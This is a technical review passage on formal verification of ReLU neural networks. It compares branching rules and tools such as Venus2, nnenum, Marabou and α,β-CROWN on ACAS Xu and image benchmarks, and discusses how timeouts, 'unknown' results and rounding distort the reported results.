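Even when a network has few inputs, splitting one input range at a time can fail to finish a proof. Suppose a network has inputs x and y between 0 and 1 and outputs x + ReLU(y − x), which equals the larger of the two inputs. The property to prove is that the output never exceeds 1. If a verifier halves both ranges n times, the box touching x = y = 1 has sides of length 2^(−n), and the triangle relaxation bounds the output there by 1 + 2^(−n)/2. This bound stays above 1 for every n, so the search never ends. Splitting the one neuron finishes the proof immediately, because the output is y when the neuron is active and x when it is inactive.

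*Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification* (Hjort and Rezine, 2026) uses this network to motivate a compromise between the two kinds of split. Its tool, DCut, chooses a neuron and cuts the input region along the plane where a linear bound on the neuron's input is zero. It then changes to a coordinate system in which the cut is parallel to an axis, so an ordinary bounding method can handle each piece. DCut finds the limits of each piece by solving linear programs that involve only the inputs and the earlier cuts, not the whole network. In deeper layers the lower and upper linear bounds on a neuron differ, so a cut can leave a third piece where the neuron is still undecided.

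DCut needed fewer subproblems than ReluVal, which halves one input at a time, on 93.53% of the ACAS Xu queries. For one query it examined 17,532 proved subproblems against ReluVal's 621,592, and for another 64 against 33,000. But it was faster on only 11.58% of the queries, because solving the linear programs took longer than the splits they saved. For networks of this size, making many quick input splits is usually faster. DCut also uses Neurify's tighter relaxation and keeps bounds from earlier steps, so the cuts may not be the only reason for its smaller trees.

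### Venus, Neurify and Marabou in 2020

Botoeva and colleagues compared Venus with three other tools on a four-core computer, allowing an hour per query. Their ACAS Xu set had 172 queries instead of the usual 186. They used 100 images with a radius of 0.05 for the MNIST classifier, which had 1,024 ReLUs, and 100 images with a radius of 0.01 for the CIFAR-10 classifier, which had 2,048. For each benchmark, the mean times in the table cover only the queries that the three best tools all solved.

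| Tool | ACAS Xu: solved of 172, mean time | MNIST: solved of 100, mean time | CIFAR-10: solved of 100, mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venus | 170, 36.4 s | 100, 9.1 s | 100, 7.4 s |
| Neurify | 167, 16.8 s | 65, 0.11 s | 76, 10.2 s |
| Marabou | 156, 498.3 s | 0 | 0 |
| NSVerify | 6 | 95, 39.9 s | 100, 45.5 s |

Venus solved the most queries on ACAS Xu and had the lowest total time, 19,643 seconds against Neurify's 23,629. But on the queries that Venus, Neurify and Marabou all solved, Neurify took less than half as long as Venus. If each unsolved query counts as a full hour, Neurify's five unsolved queries add 18,000 seconds to its total, and Venus's two add 7,200. Excluding that time, Neurify spent about 34 seconds on each query it solved and Venus about 73.

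The contrast is sharper on MNIST. Botoeva and colleagues report that Venus was 21 times faster than Neurify, but Neurify ran out of memory on 35 images, and they counted each as an hour. Those 35 hours make up all but seven seconds of Neurify's total time. On the images that the three best tools solved, Neurify was about 80 times faster than Venus. Botoeva and colleagues also found that Neurify produced counterexamples fastest, which may explain part of its speed on the images it solved.

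These results do not measure the value of choosing neurons by gradient, because the tools differ in other ways. Neurify and Venus bound the network differently, and Venus relies on the commercial solver Gurobi. The tools also had different amounts of parallelism. On ACAS Xu, Venus ran two processes for splitting and four for solving, while Neurify was limited to two threads. Botoeva and colleagues interpret the weak image results of Neurify and Marabou as evidence that input splitting does not suit images. But Neurify ran out of memory, which is weak evidence for that conclusion, especially since its published method splits neurons. Their test of Venus with and without input splitting is more informative.

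### Venus2 and nnenum in 2021

*Towards Scalable Complete Verification of Relu Neural Networks via Dependency-based Branching* tested Venus2 against seven other tools on all 186 ACAS Xu queries and 150 MNIST problems, with a 30-minute limit for each. Venus2 solved all 336. The second-best tool, nnenum, solved 293; it passes geometric sets through the network and splits ReLUs when necessary.

| Benchmark | Problems | Venus2: solved, mean time | nnenum: solved, mean time | Neurify: solved, mean time |
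|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 186 | 186, 11.3 s | 186, 1.8 s | 179, 98.9 s |
| MNIST, 2 layers, radius 0.02 | 25 | 25, 0.3 s | 25, 1.7 s | 23, 283.9 s |
| MNIST, 2 layers, radius 0.05 | 25 | 25, 2.8 s | 25, 19.1 s | 20, 395.2 s |
| MNIST, 4 layers, radius 0.02 | 25 | 25, 4.3 s | 24, 96.5 s | 23, 213.7 s |
| MNIST, 4 layers, radius 0.05 | 25 | 25, 383 s | 6, 1,268 s | 1, 1,728 s |
| MNIST, 6 layers, radius 0.02 | 25 | 25, 121 s | 21, 293 s | 18, 513 s |
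| MNIST, 6 layers, radius 0.05 | 25 | 25, 606 s | 6, 1,271 s | 1, 1,728 s |

Kouvaros and Lomuscio describe Venus2 as 145% faster than nnenum on average. Their overall means are 96.6 seconds for Venus2 and 237 seconds for nnenum, so nnenum took 145% longer and Venus2 took 59% less time. But the times in their table average about 89 and 220 seconds. The published mean of 96.6 would be correct if Venus2 had taken 480 seconds on the 4-layer network at the larger radius, and two of the paper's ablation percentages also imply that time. With either pair of means, nnenum took about two and a half times as long.

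On ACAS Xu, nnenum was six times faster than Venus2. Kouvaros and Lomuscio attribute Venus2's slower results on easy problems to the time it takes to build dependency graphs and MILP encodings. Venus2 solved 43 more problems than nnenum. Of that difference, 38 problems come from the 4-layer and 6-layer networks at radius 0.05, where Venus2 solved 50 and nnenum solved 12.

The random-branching experiment on the same images gives a rough idea of how much the dependency rule contributed to this lead. With random branching, Venus2 still solved 41 of those 50 problems, so only nine of the 38 extra problems depend on the rule. Venus2 with random branching also keeps most of its lead over the original Venus, which solved six of the 50. Most of the improvement must come from other parts of Venus2, such as dividing a problem into several smaller MILPs or using better bounds. By 2021, according to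 its developers' competition entry, the tool adjusted each neuron's relaxation to reduce the error in later layers. Parallel solving explains less of the improvement, because a single-threaded Venus2 solved 45.

The organisers of the 2021 competition ran the tools on cloud computers, which provides a check on other hardware. On ACAS Xu, nnenum solved 185 queries and Venus2 solved 184. On the same three MNIST architectures, with 15 images each at radii of 0.03 and 0.05, both solved 47 of 90. Venus2 found 16 counterexamples and 31 proofs, while nnenum found 12 counterexamples and 35 proofs. Venus2's lead probably disappeared because of the time limits, which were two minutes for the 2-layer network and five for the others. Venus2 had averaged more than six minutes on the hard problems where it was ahead.

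By then, the leading tools solved nearly the same number of ACAS Xu queries. Four tools solved 185, Venus2 solved 184 and Marabou 183, all within 116 seconds per query. Their splitting rules ranged from Venus2's dependency rule to DeepSplit, which VeriNet used to estimate indirect effects. A new rule can still be faster on these networks, but it can hardly solve more queries.

### A learned rule inside Marabou

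It is a cleaner test to compare splitting rules within the same verifier. In *Learning to Split*, Swisa and Katz train a program by trial and reward (reinforcement learning) to choose splits in Marabou. They compare the learned rule with BaBSR, Pseudo-Impact and Polarity, which is Wu and colleagues' preference for symmetric bounds.

For each candidate neuron, the learned rule receives the pre-activation bounds, the neuron's current state and its scores under existing rules. It also receives the search depth, the number of splits so far and the number of neurons still undecided. It then chooses which neuron to split and which of its two states to examine first. Training starts with demonstrations by existing rules and continues with the program's own choices. It covers 45,000 splits in total and takes about two hours.

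The reward for a split is

−a/(2^k − 1),

where k is the number of undecided neurons before the split and a is the number of splits that the search makes in the resulting subtree. If k is 10 and the subtree takes 31 splits, the reward is −31/1,023, or about −0.03. Dividing by the largest possible subtree makes rewards at different depths comparable, but it also makes them vanish near the top. With 100 undecided neurons, even a million splits would give a penalty smaller than 10^(−24), so the reward cannot distinguish a good choice from a terrible one. The program probably learned its early decisions mainly from the demonstrations.

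Swisa and Katz tested two sets of ACAS Xu queries. The safety set checks four standard properties on all 45 networks, for 180 queries. The robustness set tests whether one of the networks gives the same advice when its inputs change slightly, using 1,000 random inputs and three perturbation radii, for 3,000 queries. Each run used one processor and had a one-hour limit. The results cover 170 safety queries and 2,970 robustness queries because they used the rest for training.

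| Rule | Safety: proved, refuted, timeouts | Safety: mean time | Robustness: proved, refuted, timeouts | Robustness: mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 105, 42, 23 | 693 s | 2,595, 253, 122 | 328 s |
| Polarity | 103, 40, 27 | 771 s | 2,574, 252, 144 | 349 s |
| BaBSR | 104, 41, 25 | 776 s | 2,550, 244, 176 | 377 s |
| Pseudo-Impact | 84, 23, 63 | 1,347 s | 2,319, 88, 563 | 750 s |

The learned rule solved the most queries and had the lowest mean time on both sets, but it solved only two more safety queries and 22 more robustness queries than the next-best rule, or about 1% in each case. Swisa and Katz do not report repeating the training, so differences this small could partly reflect a lucky run. They count each timeout as an hour, which accounts for the learned rule's entire time advantage over Polarity. On the safety queries that each rule solved, both averaged about 238 seconds.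 The learned rule also needed slightly more iterations of Marabou's main loop than Polarity, so its searches were not shorter overall.

Swisa and Katz say they trained on about 5% of the queries in each set. That matches the ten missing safety queries, but 5% of the robustness set would be 150 queries, and only 30 are missing. Either they trained on fewer robustness queries than stated, or the robustness results include some queries used in training.

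Training saves time overall only across many queries. The learned rule was about 20 seconds faster than Polarity per robustness query, so it takes about 350 queries to make up for two hours of training. On the safety set, it takes about 90. This suits Swisa and Katz's aim of checking the same network repeatedly under different conditions.

Pseudo-Impact's weak results do not hold on other networks. When Davis and colleagues compared it with BaBSR in Marabou, mostly on MNIST classifiers, the two rules solved nearly the same number of problems. In the ACAS Xu tests, Marabou split only neurons, which is not the fastest approach for a network with five inputs. The best of the four rules left 23 of 170 safety queries unsolved after an hour on one processor, while several tools in the 2021 competition left only one of 186 unsolved after two minutes on larger machines. A user with ACAS Xu queries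 would therefore do better to change tools than to choose among these rules.

### The competition in 2025 and 2026

The annual competition, VNN-COMP, is the broadest comparison of current tools. α,β-CROWN won it every year from 2021 to 2026, and Wyllie (2024) reported the fourth of these wins in *Zhang team reaches new heights in neural network verification*. The table lists the rankings from Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, and from Ladner and colleagues, along with what the developers disclose about splitting.

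| Tool | Place in 2025 | Place in 2026 | How it splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 1 | Neurons or inputs; FSB is the standard rule for neurons |
| Vibecheck | – | 2 | Branch and bound on a graphics processor; rule not named |
| PyRAT | 3 | 3 | Inputs on small problems, using a rule called ReCIPH; neurons on larger ReLU networks |
| NeuralSAT | 2 | 4 | Search with conflict clauses; rule not named |
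| NNV | 5 | 5 | Increasingly exact set computations; no branching rule named |
| CORA | 4 | 6 | Inputs and neurons together |
| nnenum | 6 | 11 | Splits ReLUs while passing sets through the network; rule not named |

The same group at Stony Brook developed Vibecheck and nnenum. They built Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, and entered it on every benchmark. They entered nnenum on only 12, which lowers nnenum's ranking because the final score is the sum of the results from all benchmarks. Another newcomer, Bright, came seventh. Its developers include Elena Botoeva, who led the work on Venus. They designed Bright so that researchers can easily add their own branching rules.

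The rankings provide little evidence about those rules, because an answer after one second earns as much as one just before the time limit. Hardware matters too. Teams choose among cloud computers of similar price, and in 2026 the top eight tools all ran on a machine with a graphics processor. König and colleagues point out that fair comparison is difficult because a tool that needs only one processor core can work on many queries at once, while a tool for graphics processors typically uses the whole device for a single query.

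α,β-CROWN's lead also comes partly from methods other than branching. Its developers found in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* that learning inequalities from closed subproblems consistently increased the number of problems it could verify. For 2025 they added a method that removes already proved parts of a subproblem's region and tightens the bounds inside the network. They report that this method cut the total running time by more than half on one group of control problems, and they don't attribute the reduction to any change in the branching rule.

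SuperSimple, a 2026 competition entry, does not branch. It searches for a counterexample, then tries to prove the property with a quick bounding method and, if that fails, with a tighter version of the same method. If both fail, it returns "unknown". It came ninth out of 13, ahead of nnenum. Its rank is partly due to entering every benchmark, but the result also means that many competition problems do not test a branching rule at all.

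Developers also receive the benchmarks in advance and tune their tools to them. König and colleagues instead tested several verifiers as a user might, without tuning them, on 79 MNIST and CIFAR classifiers. No tool was best on every problem. They found the same when they reanalysed the 2022 competition, where nnenum and PEREGRiNN had similar totals on fully connected networks but each solved many problems that the other did not. They suggest running several verifiers together, or training a model to pick one for each problem. A fixed ranking of branching rules based on average performance may likewise hide the problems on which a lower-ranked rule does better.

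### Which comparisons changed only the rule

None of the comparisons below tests random, gradient-based and dependency-based rules in the same verifier.

| Comparison | Rules | Verifier | Benchmark | Was the rule the only change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Botoeva and colleagues | Input splitting followed by the MILP solver's choice; rules of three other tools | Venus, Neurify, Marabou, NSVerify | ACAS Xu, MNIST, CIFAR-10 | No |
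| Kouvaros and Lomuscio, whole tools | Dependency degree; rules of seven other tools | Venus2, nnenum, Neurify and others | ACAS Xu, MNIST | No |
| Kouvaros and Lomuscio, ablation | Dependency degree, random | Venus2 | MNIST | Probably; the random version may also have fixed fewer neurons |
| Khedr and colleagues | Largest slack, random, smallest slack | PEREGRiNN | MNIST | Yes, within each layer |
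| De Palma and colleagues | FSB, BaBSR, modified BaBSR, learned | Their own | CIFAR-10 | Yes |
| Henriksen and Lomuscio | DeepSplit with and without indirect effects | DeepSplit | MNIST | Yes, but the rule can also choose inputs |
| Directional Relaxation Gap paper | Directional Relaxation Gap and variants, BaBSR, FSB | α,β-CROWN | CIFAR-10, MNIST | Yes |
| Davis and colleagues | Two-level lookahead, FSB | α,β-CROWN | Image classifiers | Yes, for the first rounds |
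| Davis and colleagues | Two-level lookahead, BaBSR, Pseudo-Impact | Marabou | NAP, NN4Sys, MNIST | No; lookahead also fixes neurons |
| Swisa and Katz | Learned, Polarity, BaBSR, Pseudo-Impact | Marabou | ACAS Xu | Yes, after the first three levels |
| Koller and colleagues | Enclosure gradient, local gradient | CORA | ACAS Xu, safeNLP | Yes, but for inputs and neurons together |
| Rubies-Royo and colleagues | Shadow prices, smear value | Their own | ACAS Xu | Yes, but for inputs only |
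| Hjort and Rezine | Cuts guided by neurons, halving of inputs | DCut, ReluVal | ACAS Xu | No |
| VNN-COMP 2021, 2025 and 2026 | Each tool's own | All entrants | Competition benchmarks | No |

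## When the verifier returns no answer

Much of the difference between rules in these comparisons comes from problems that one rule solved and another left undecided. A complete verifier is guaranteed to solve all of them eventually only if it has unlimited time and memory, no cap on the number of splits, a bounding method that is exact once every neuron is fixed, and freedom to split any unstable neuron.

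### Limits on time, memory and splits

The most familiar cause is the time limit. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026) note in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* that verifiers for large networks routinely have one, so they are incomplete in practice even when their algorithm is complete. The limit may depend more on a total time budget than on the problem itself. For the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues let benchmark designers set the limits but capped their total at six hours per benchmark, enough for six problems of an hour each or 100 of 3.6 minutes each. A verifier can also run out of memory first, as Neurify did on 35 of 100 MNIST images, and then more time alone does not help.

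A cap on the number of splits has a similar effect, except that the result does not depend on the computer's speed. In the four-neuron network, random selection finishes the proof in one run out of six with a cap of two splits, and in half of all runs with a cap of three. The remaining runs end undecided.

If a search stops early, the weakest bound among its subproblems is still a valid bound for the whole region, and Wang and colleagues use their verifier to get such bounds. For example, a verifier that splits only neuron b does not prove that y < 3.2, but it does prove that y ≤ 3.35.

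### Bounds that ignore the splits

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) identified a less obvious cause in *Fast and Complete*. They showed that branch and bound is complete only if its bounding method can detect contradictory splits, whereas earlier work had usually assumed that considering every possible subproblem was enough. Linear programming can detect these contradictions, but basic bound propagation, which is much faster on a graphics processor, ignores the inequality that each split adds.

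In the four-neuron network, fixing b active and a inactive is contradictory, because a is always active when b is. But basic bound propagation sets the output of a to zero and the output of b to x₁ − 0.5, uses the upper lines for c and d, and obtains

f ≥ 3.2 − (x₁ − 0.5) − (x₂ + 1)/4 − 3(x₃ + 1)/2.

The minimum over the box is −0.8, at x₁ = x₂ = x₃ = 1, where a is in fact active. Fixing c and d as active as well leaves the bound at −0.8. No neuron is then left to split, and the case remains unresolved.

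Xu and colleagues used bound propagation wherever possible and called a linear-programming solver only when necessary to check whether the splits were compatible. On standard benchmarks, this was about 30 times faster than a basic search that used linear programming throughout.

Beta-CROWN, the method of Wang and colleagues, includes the split constraints in the bound computation. It subtracts βz from the expression it is minimising for each neuron fixed active and adds βz for each neuron fixed inactive, with a separate multiplier β ≥ 0 for each split. These terms are zero or negative on inputs that satisfy the splits, so the new minimum is still a valid lower bound. The verifier adds the terms during the backward pass and adjusts the multipliers together with the slopes α to raise the bound.

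In the contradictory case, giving a and b the same multiplier β adds β(a − b) = β(x₂ + 1.1), which is at least 0.1β everywhere in the box. With c and d still on their upper lines, the bound becomes −0.3 + 0.1β for any β of at least 1/4. Setting β = 4 raises the bound to 0.1, which closes the case. The bound grows without limit as β increases, which is how the method recognises an empty subproblem.

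The multipliers also help when some input does satisfy the splits. For f(x) = 0.25 − ReLU(x) + ReLU(2x), with the first neuron active and the second inactive, ignoring the constraints gave a bound of −0.75. A multiplier of 1/2 on the second neuron adds x, which cancels the −x from the first neuron and gives the exact minimum of 0.25.

Wang and colleagues prove that branch and bound with this method is complete, because the best multipliers give the exact minimum once every unstable neuron is fixed. Any other multipliers still give a valid bound, so the verifier stays sound if the adjustment stops early, but it may be unable to decide a fully split case.

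Some algorithms need an exact final bound to avoid wrong answers as well as missing ones. The pseudocode in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a violation whenever a fully split case has a negative bound. With basic bound propagation, it could report that the four-neuron network is unsafe after splitting neuron *a* first, although the property holds.

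### Splitting only the differences between two runs

Some verifiers are incomplete by design. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents one, SABRE, which checks whether any two inputs that differ by at most ε in every coordinate produce outputs that differ by at most δ. The robustness checks described so far instead compare many inputs with one fixed picture.

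For each neuron, SABRE uses the difference between the two runs in the ReLU's input, Δz, and in its output, Δh. Fukuda and colleagues call this pair a relational neuron. A split restricts Δz to be at least zero or at most zero, which leaves the ReLU undecided in both runs.

Suppose Δz lies between −1 and 1. When Δz is zero, the two ReLUs have equal inputs, so Δh must also be zero, but before the split the relaxation allows any Δh from −1/2 to 1/2. In the branch where Δz ≥ 0, the relaxation becomes 0 ≤ Δh ≤ Δz, which removes this error. But when Δz is 1, Δh can still be 0 if both ReLUs are inactive or 1 if both are active. Relational splits do not separate these cases, so a problem can remain unresolved after SABRE has split every relational neuron.

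The table compares SABRE with a random choice of relational neurons and with two rules that split individual neurons. All four first run an existing method, RaVeN, which does not split neurons. Their columns show only the number of additional problems they solved after RaVeN.

| Benchmark | Problems | RaVeN | SABRE | Random relational | Individual, two rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 230 | 42 | 67 | 44 | 12, 9 |
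| MNIST, fully connected | 156 | 31 | 54 | 44 | 23, 27 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 156 | 23 | 27 | 11 | 6, 8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 158 | 10 | 23 | 8 | 28, 31 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 117 | 9 | 33 | 9 | 24, 23 |

Splitting individual neurons could in principle settle every problem, but within the time limit it solved fewer than SABRE on four of the five benchmarks. On ACAS Xu, even random relational splits solved more than three times as many problems as either individual rule, so most of the gain there came from the kind of split. The choice of neuron mattered more on the traffic signs, where random relational splits solved 9 problems and SABRE solved 33. SABRE still left 121 of the 230 ACAS Xu problems unsolved after seven minutes each.

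On CIFAR-10, SABRE solved fewer problems than each individual rule when ε was 1/256 (5 versus 16), but more when ε was 3/256 (8 versus 4). Fukuda and colleagues explain that a small ε keeps the differences small throughout the network, so splitting them removes little error. They also found that the CIFAR-10 network had many more unstable neurons than the other convolutional networks, which further reduced the effect of each relational split.

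### How timeouts distort speed figures

Undecided problems make average running times hard to interpret. Suppose we run two rules on eight easy problems and two hard ones. Rule A takes 10 seconds on each easy problem and would need 10,000 seconds for each hard one. Rule B takes 20 seconds on each easy problem and 900 on each hard one.

| Measure | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean over the problems each rule solved, limit 1,000 s | 10 s | 196 s |
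| Mean with timeouts counted at the limit, limit 100 s | 28 s | 36 s |
| The same, limit 1,000 s | 208 s | 196 s |
| The same, limit 3,600 s | 728 s | 196 s |
| Mean with no limit | 2,008 s | 196 s |
| Mean over problems both solved, limit 1,000 s | 10 s | 20 s |
| Median over all ten problems | 10 s | 20 s |
| Solved within 15 s, 100 s and 1,000 s | 8, 8, 8 | 0, 8, 10 |

Averaging over only the solved problems makes A look almost 20 times faster, because it leaves out the problems on which A failed. Counting each timeout as the full time limit includes those problems, but records 1,000 seconds for one that would take A 10,000. The ranking then depends on the limit, with A ahead at 100 seconds and B ahead at 1,000.

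The median and the mean over problems that A and B both solve correctly show that A is faster on easy problems, but neither shows that B solves more problems. Reporting the median alongside the mean at least shows that a few slow problems dominate the mean. A curve of the number of problems solved against time is the most informative report, because it shows A ahead at first and B ahead later.

Real verifiers can also have a lower mean time than others but time out more often. Wang and colleagues list earlier results for the Base network on CIFAR-10, with a limit of one hour for each of 100 properties. OVAL had a mean time of 662 seconds and timed out on 16 properties, while ERAN, another verifier, had a mean of 806 seconds and timed out on 5. ERAN's mean was higher because it took longer on the properties it solved.

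In the same table, Beta-CROWN averages 118 seconds with FSB and 226 with BaBSR. The difference comes almost entirely from timeouts, of which there were 3 with FSB and 6 with BaBSR. If each timeout counts as an hour, timeouts add 108 seconds to the FSB mean and 216 to the BaBSR mean. On the properties it solved, Beta-CROWN averaged about 10 or 11 seconds with either rule.

Fukuda and colleagues express times as a percentage of the time limit and average them over problems that at least one of the compared methods solved. This excludes problems that no method solved, which would pull all the averages towards 100%. They still count a failure as 100%, however much longer the method would have needed.

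### What "unknown" means for a safety claim

An "unknown" result means that the verifier found neither a proof nor a counterexample. The property may be true or false, so a safety claim cannot rely on that result. When a test covers many inputs, the share with a proof is a lower limit on the share for which the property holds, and the share without a counterexample is an upper limit.

The gap between the share of images proven safe and the share that attacks fail to break varies greatly. On one CIFAR-10 network, Wang and colleagues proved that 46.5% of 200 images keep their correct label under every allowed change, while attacks failed to change the label of 65.0%, so the true share could be anywhere between the two. On an MNIST network, the figures were 72.7% and 73.2%. A low share of proofs can therefore reflect a weak verifier as much as a weak network. It would also be risky to assume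 that undecided images are safe as often as decided ones, since the verifier found them hardest.

Treating every "unknown" as a violation is cautious but can mislead. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban study explanations that identify which input features determine a classification. The algorithm goes through the features one at a time and checks whether the classification can change if that feature varies along with those already found harmless. Older methods include a feature in the explanation if the verifier finds a counterexample or times out.

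In one example with nine features, the older method selects features 6, 7 and 9, although the verifier found a counterexample only for feature 6 and timed out on the other two. The new method labels feature 7 "unknown" and lets it vary in later queries. The verifier then finds counterexamples for features 8 and 9. On an MNIST image and a network with about 230,000 ReLUs, the older method's explanation covered a large part of the image. The pixels with counterexamples covered only a small part and pointed to a recognisable change in the digit.

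### Visiting the most suspicious subproblems first

If a property is false, the search can stop at the first counterexample, so it matters which subproblem the verifier examines next. Zhang, Bandara and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees*, rank open subproblems by

λ · depth/K + (1 − λ) · p/p_min,

where p is the subproblem's negative lower bound on f, p_min is the lowest such bound, K is the number of ReLUs and λ is 0.5. Their tool, Oliva, prefers subproblems with very negative bounds and many splits. A bound that remains negative after many splits is more likely to reflect a real violation, because less relaxation error is left. In practice p has far more influence on the score. In a network with 3,172 ReLUs, being 20 splits deep adds only about 0.003.

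Zhang and colleagues compared Oliva with a baseline that used the same bounding method and the same branching rule, DeepSplit, but visited subproblems in the order it created them. Within 1,000 seconds per problem, Oliva solved 539 of 690 problems and the baseline solved 276. The median speedup was 2.2, the mean 7.3 and the maximum 81, so a minority of very large speedups raised the mean. Oliva was clearly faster when a counterexample existed and about as fast as the baseline when the property was true. This fits the earlier argument that the order in which a verifier visits subproblems does not change the size of a proof.

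A version that chooses which ReLU to split partly at random solved 11 problems that the standard version missed, but it failed on 40 that the standard version solved. Because the random seed affects the search path, repeating a failed run with a different seed can find a counterexample.

Ren and colleagues tested Oliva and α,β-CROWN on 500 problems from the same five networks, along with their own tool, BMiner.

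| Tool | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oliva | 284 | 44 | 172 |
| α,β-CROWN | 364 | 7 | 129 |
| BMiner | 373 | 12 | 115 |

Oliva found by far the most counterexamples but the fewest proofs. In the 2025 test, it had solved 539 problems to α,β-CROWN's 307. A test set with more false properties favours Oliva, so the total number of solved problems is a poor summary of either tool. Both studies describe machines with eight processor cores and mention no graphics processor, and α,β-CROWN is at a disadvantage without one.

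BMiner saves time by skipping subproblems along a path. If the bound is −2 at the root and −1.2 after four splits, it has risen by 0.2 per split and should reach zero after ten. BMiner makes all ten splits at once and then computes the bound. If the branch closes, BMiner searches backwards for the earliest split at which the branch would have closed, since every unnecessary split leaves another subproblem to check.

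This reduced α,β-CROWN's average time by 17 to 29%, depending on the network, but a wrong prediction made the verifier up to 16.7% slower. BMiner also takes all the neurons for one jump from a single ranking, so the later choices do not reflect the effects of the earlier ones.

### Rounding errors

Rounding can make a verifier give a wrong answer instead of none. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) argues that theoretically sound verifiers prove properties of a network computed with full precision, whereas a deployed network rounds its results. The rounded result can depend on the number format and even the order of operations. In 32-bit arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, because the format cannot represent 100,000,001. Doing the subtraction first gives the correct result, 1. If f is this result minus 0.5, it is −0.5 in the first case and 0.5 in the second, so the order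 of operations determines whether the property appears to hold.

One alternative is to verify the program that runs the network, including its rounding. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports that software verifiers do not scale well to large networks, so practitioners either return to models with infinite precision or rely on testing.

Rounding also makes counterexamples hard to judge. Earlier editions of the verification competition accepted counterexamples that violated the stated constraints by no more than a small tolerance. As Ladner and colleagues explain, one tool could then prove a property while another reported a counterexample just outside the permitted region, and both answers could count as correct.

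Since 2026, the input has had to satisfy the constraints exactly. If the recomputed output falls short of a violation by at most 0.0001, the tool still receives full points, but the organisers do not use its answer to penalise a tool that proved the property. The recomputation also involves rounding, so a counterexample very close to the boundary can pass with one version of the software and fail with another. The organisers use a fixed software version, which makes the result reproducible but does not establish whether the exact network violates the property.
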